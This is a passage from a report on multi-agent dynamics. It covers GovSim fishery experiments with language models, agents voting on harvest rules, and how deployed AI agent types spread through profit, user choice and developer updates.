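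We can't tell from the price increases whether sellers who reset gain more than their rivals. A rival that follows to $19 has the lower price, so it will probably win the next sale, and at a higher price than before the reset. As with forecasters in the L and H game, part of the benefit goes to agents who did nothing to create it, but here customers pay for it.

### Language models that share a fishery

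GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests language models on the fishing example from the start of this report. The agents play fishers who decide each month how much to catch and then discuss their decisions. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a run lasts at most 12 months and stops if the stock collapses. This makes GovSim a poor test for cycles, because it leaves no time for the stock to recover and the fishers to return.

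*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, and that most failures happened because the models could not reason about the long-term consequences of fishing. It also cites a 2025 study in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a common resource better than myopic ones.

But even if a group does better with foresight, a single far-sighted fisher may not. Suppose a fish left in the water becomes two by next month, and five fishers share the catch equally. A fisher who leaves one behind gives up one fish now and gets back only 0.4 of a fish next month. A fisher who foresees this exactly and cares only about their own catch will take the fish. Far-sighted agents can therefore protect the stock only if they have some way to make one another hold back.

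Even agents that can make rules may not adopt the ones they need. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write harvest rules as short programs and vote on them. In one setting, where the fishery couldn't feed all five, the agents readily drafted rules that would save the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

### What makes a type spread in practice

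Deployed systems spread because investors expect a profit, users choose a product or developers change it. These causes can favour different types of agent, and replicator dynamics alone don't explain how the systems spread.

Selection by profit comes closest to replicator selection, because people invest more in whatever earns more. But battery investors compare a battery's profit with what they could earn elsewhere, so batteries that only react can spread even if they earn no more than batteries that forecast. Installed batteries also stay on the grid when profits fall, although their owners can change the software.

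Users can choose the better type of agent only if they can tell which it is. In the mixed groups on the two roads, people believed on average that 63% to 69% of the players were AI agents, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%. They still found the emptier road by learning from their own trips. Someone who delegates the choice to an agent may never see how long the other road would have taken, and so has less reason to switch to a better agent.

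Developers can change a whole population at once. If every driver in the experiment used GPT-5.4 mini with the tip, and its provider replaced it with GPT-6 Luna at the default setting, the average trip would lengthen from 64 to 92 minutes without any driver choosing the new behaviour. Replicator dynamics doesn't include sudden switches of a whole population to a type that does worse.

Grid operators also change the rules when the swings become too large. The proposed Dutch speed limit would apply to every unit that reacts to the published signal. It could calm the grid without making forecasters more common, and might reduce their advantage, because smaller swings leave less to predict.
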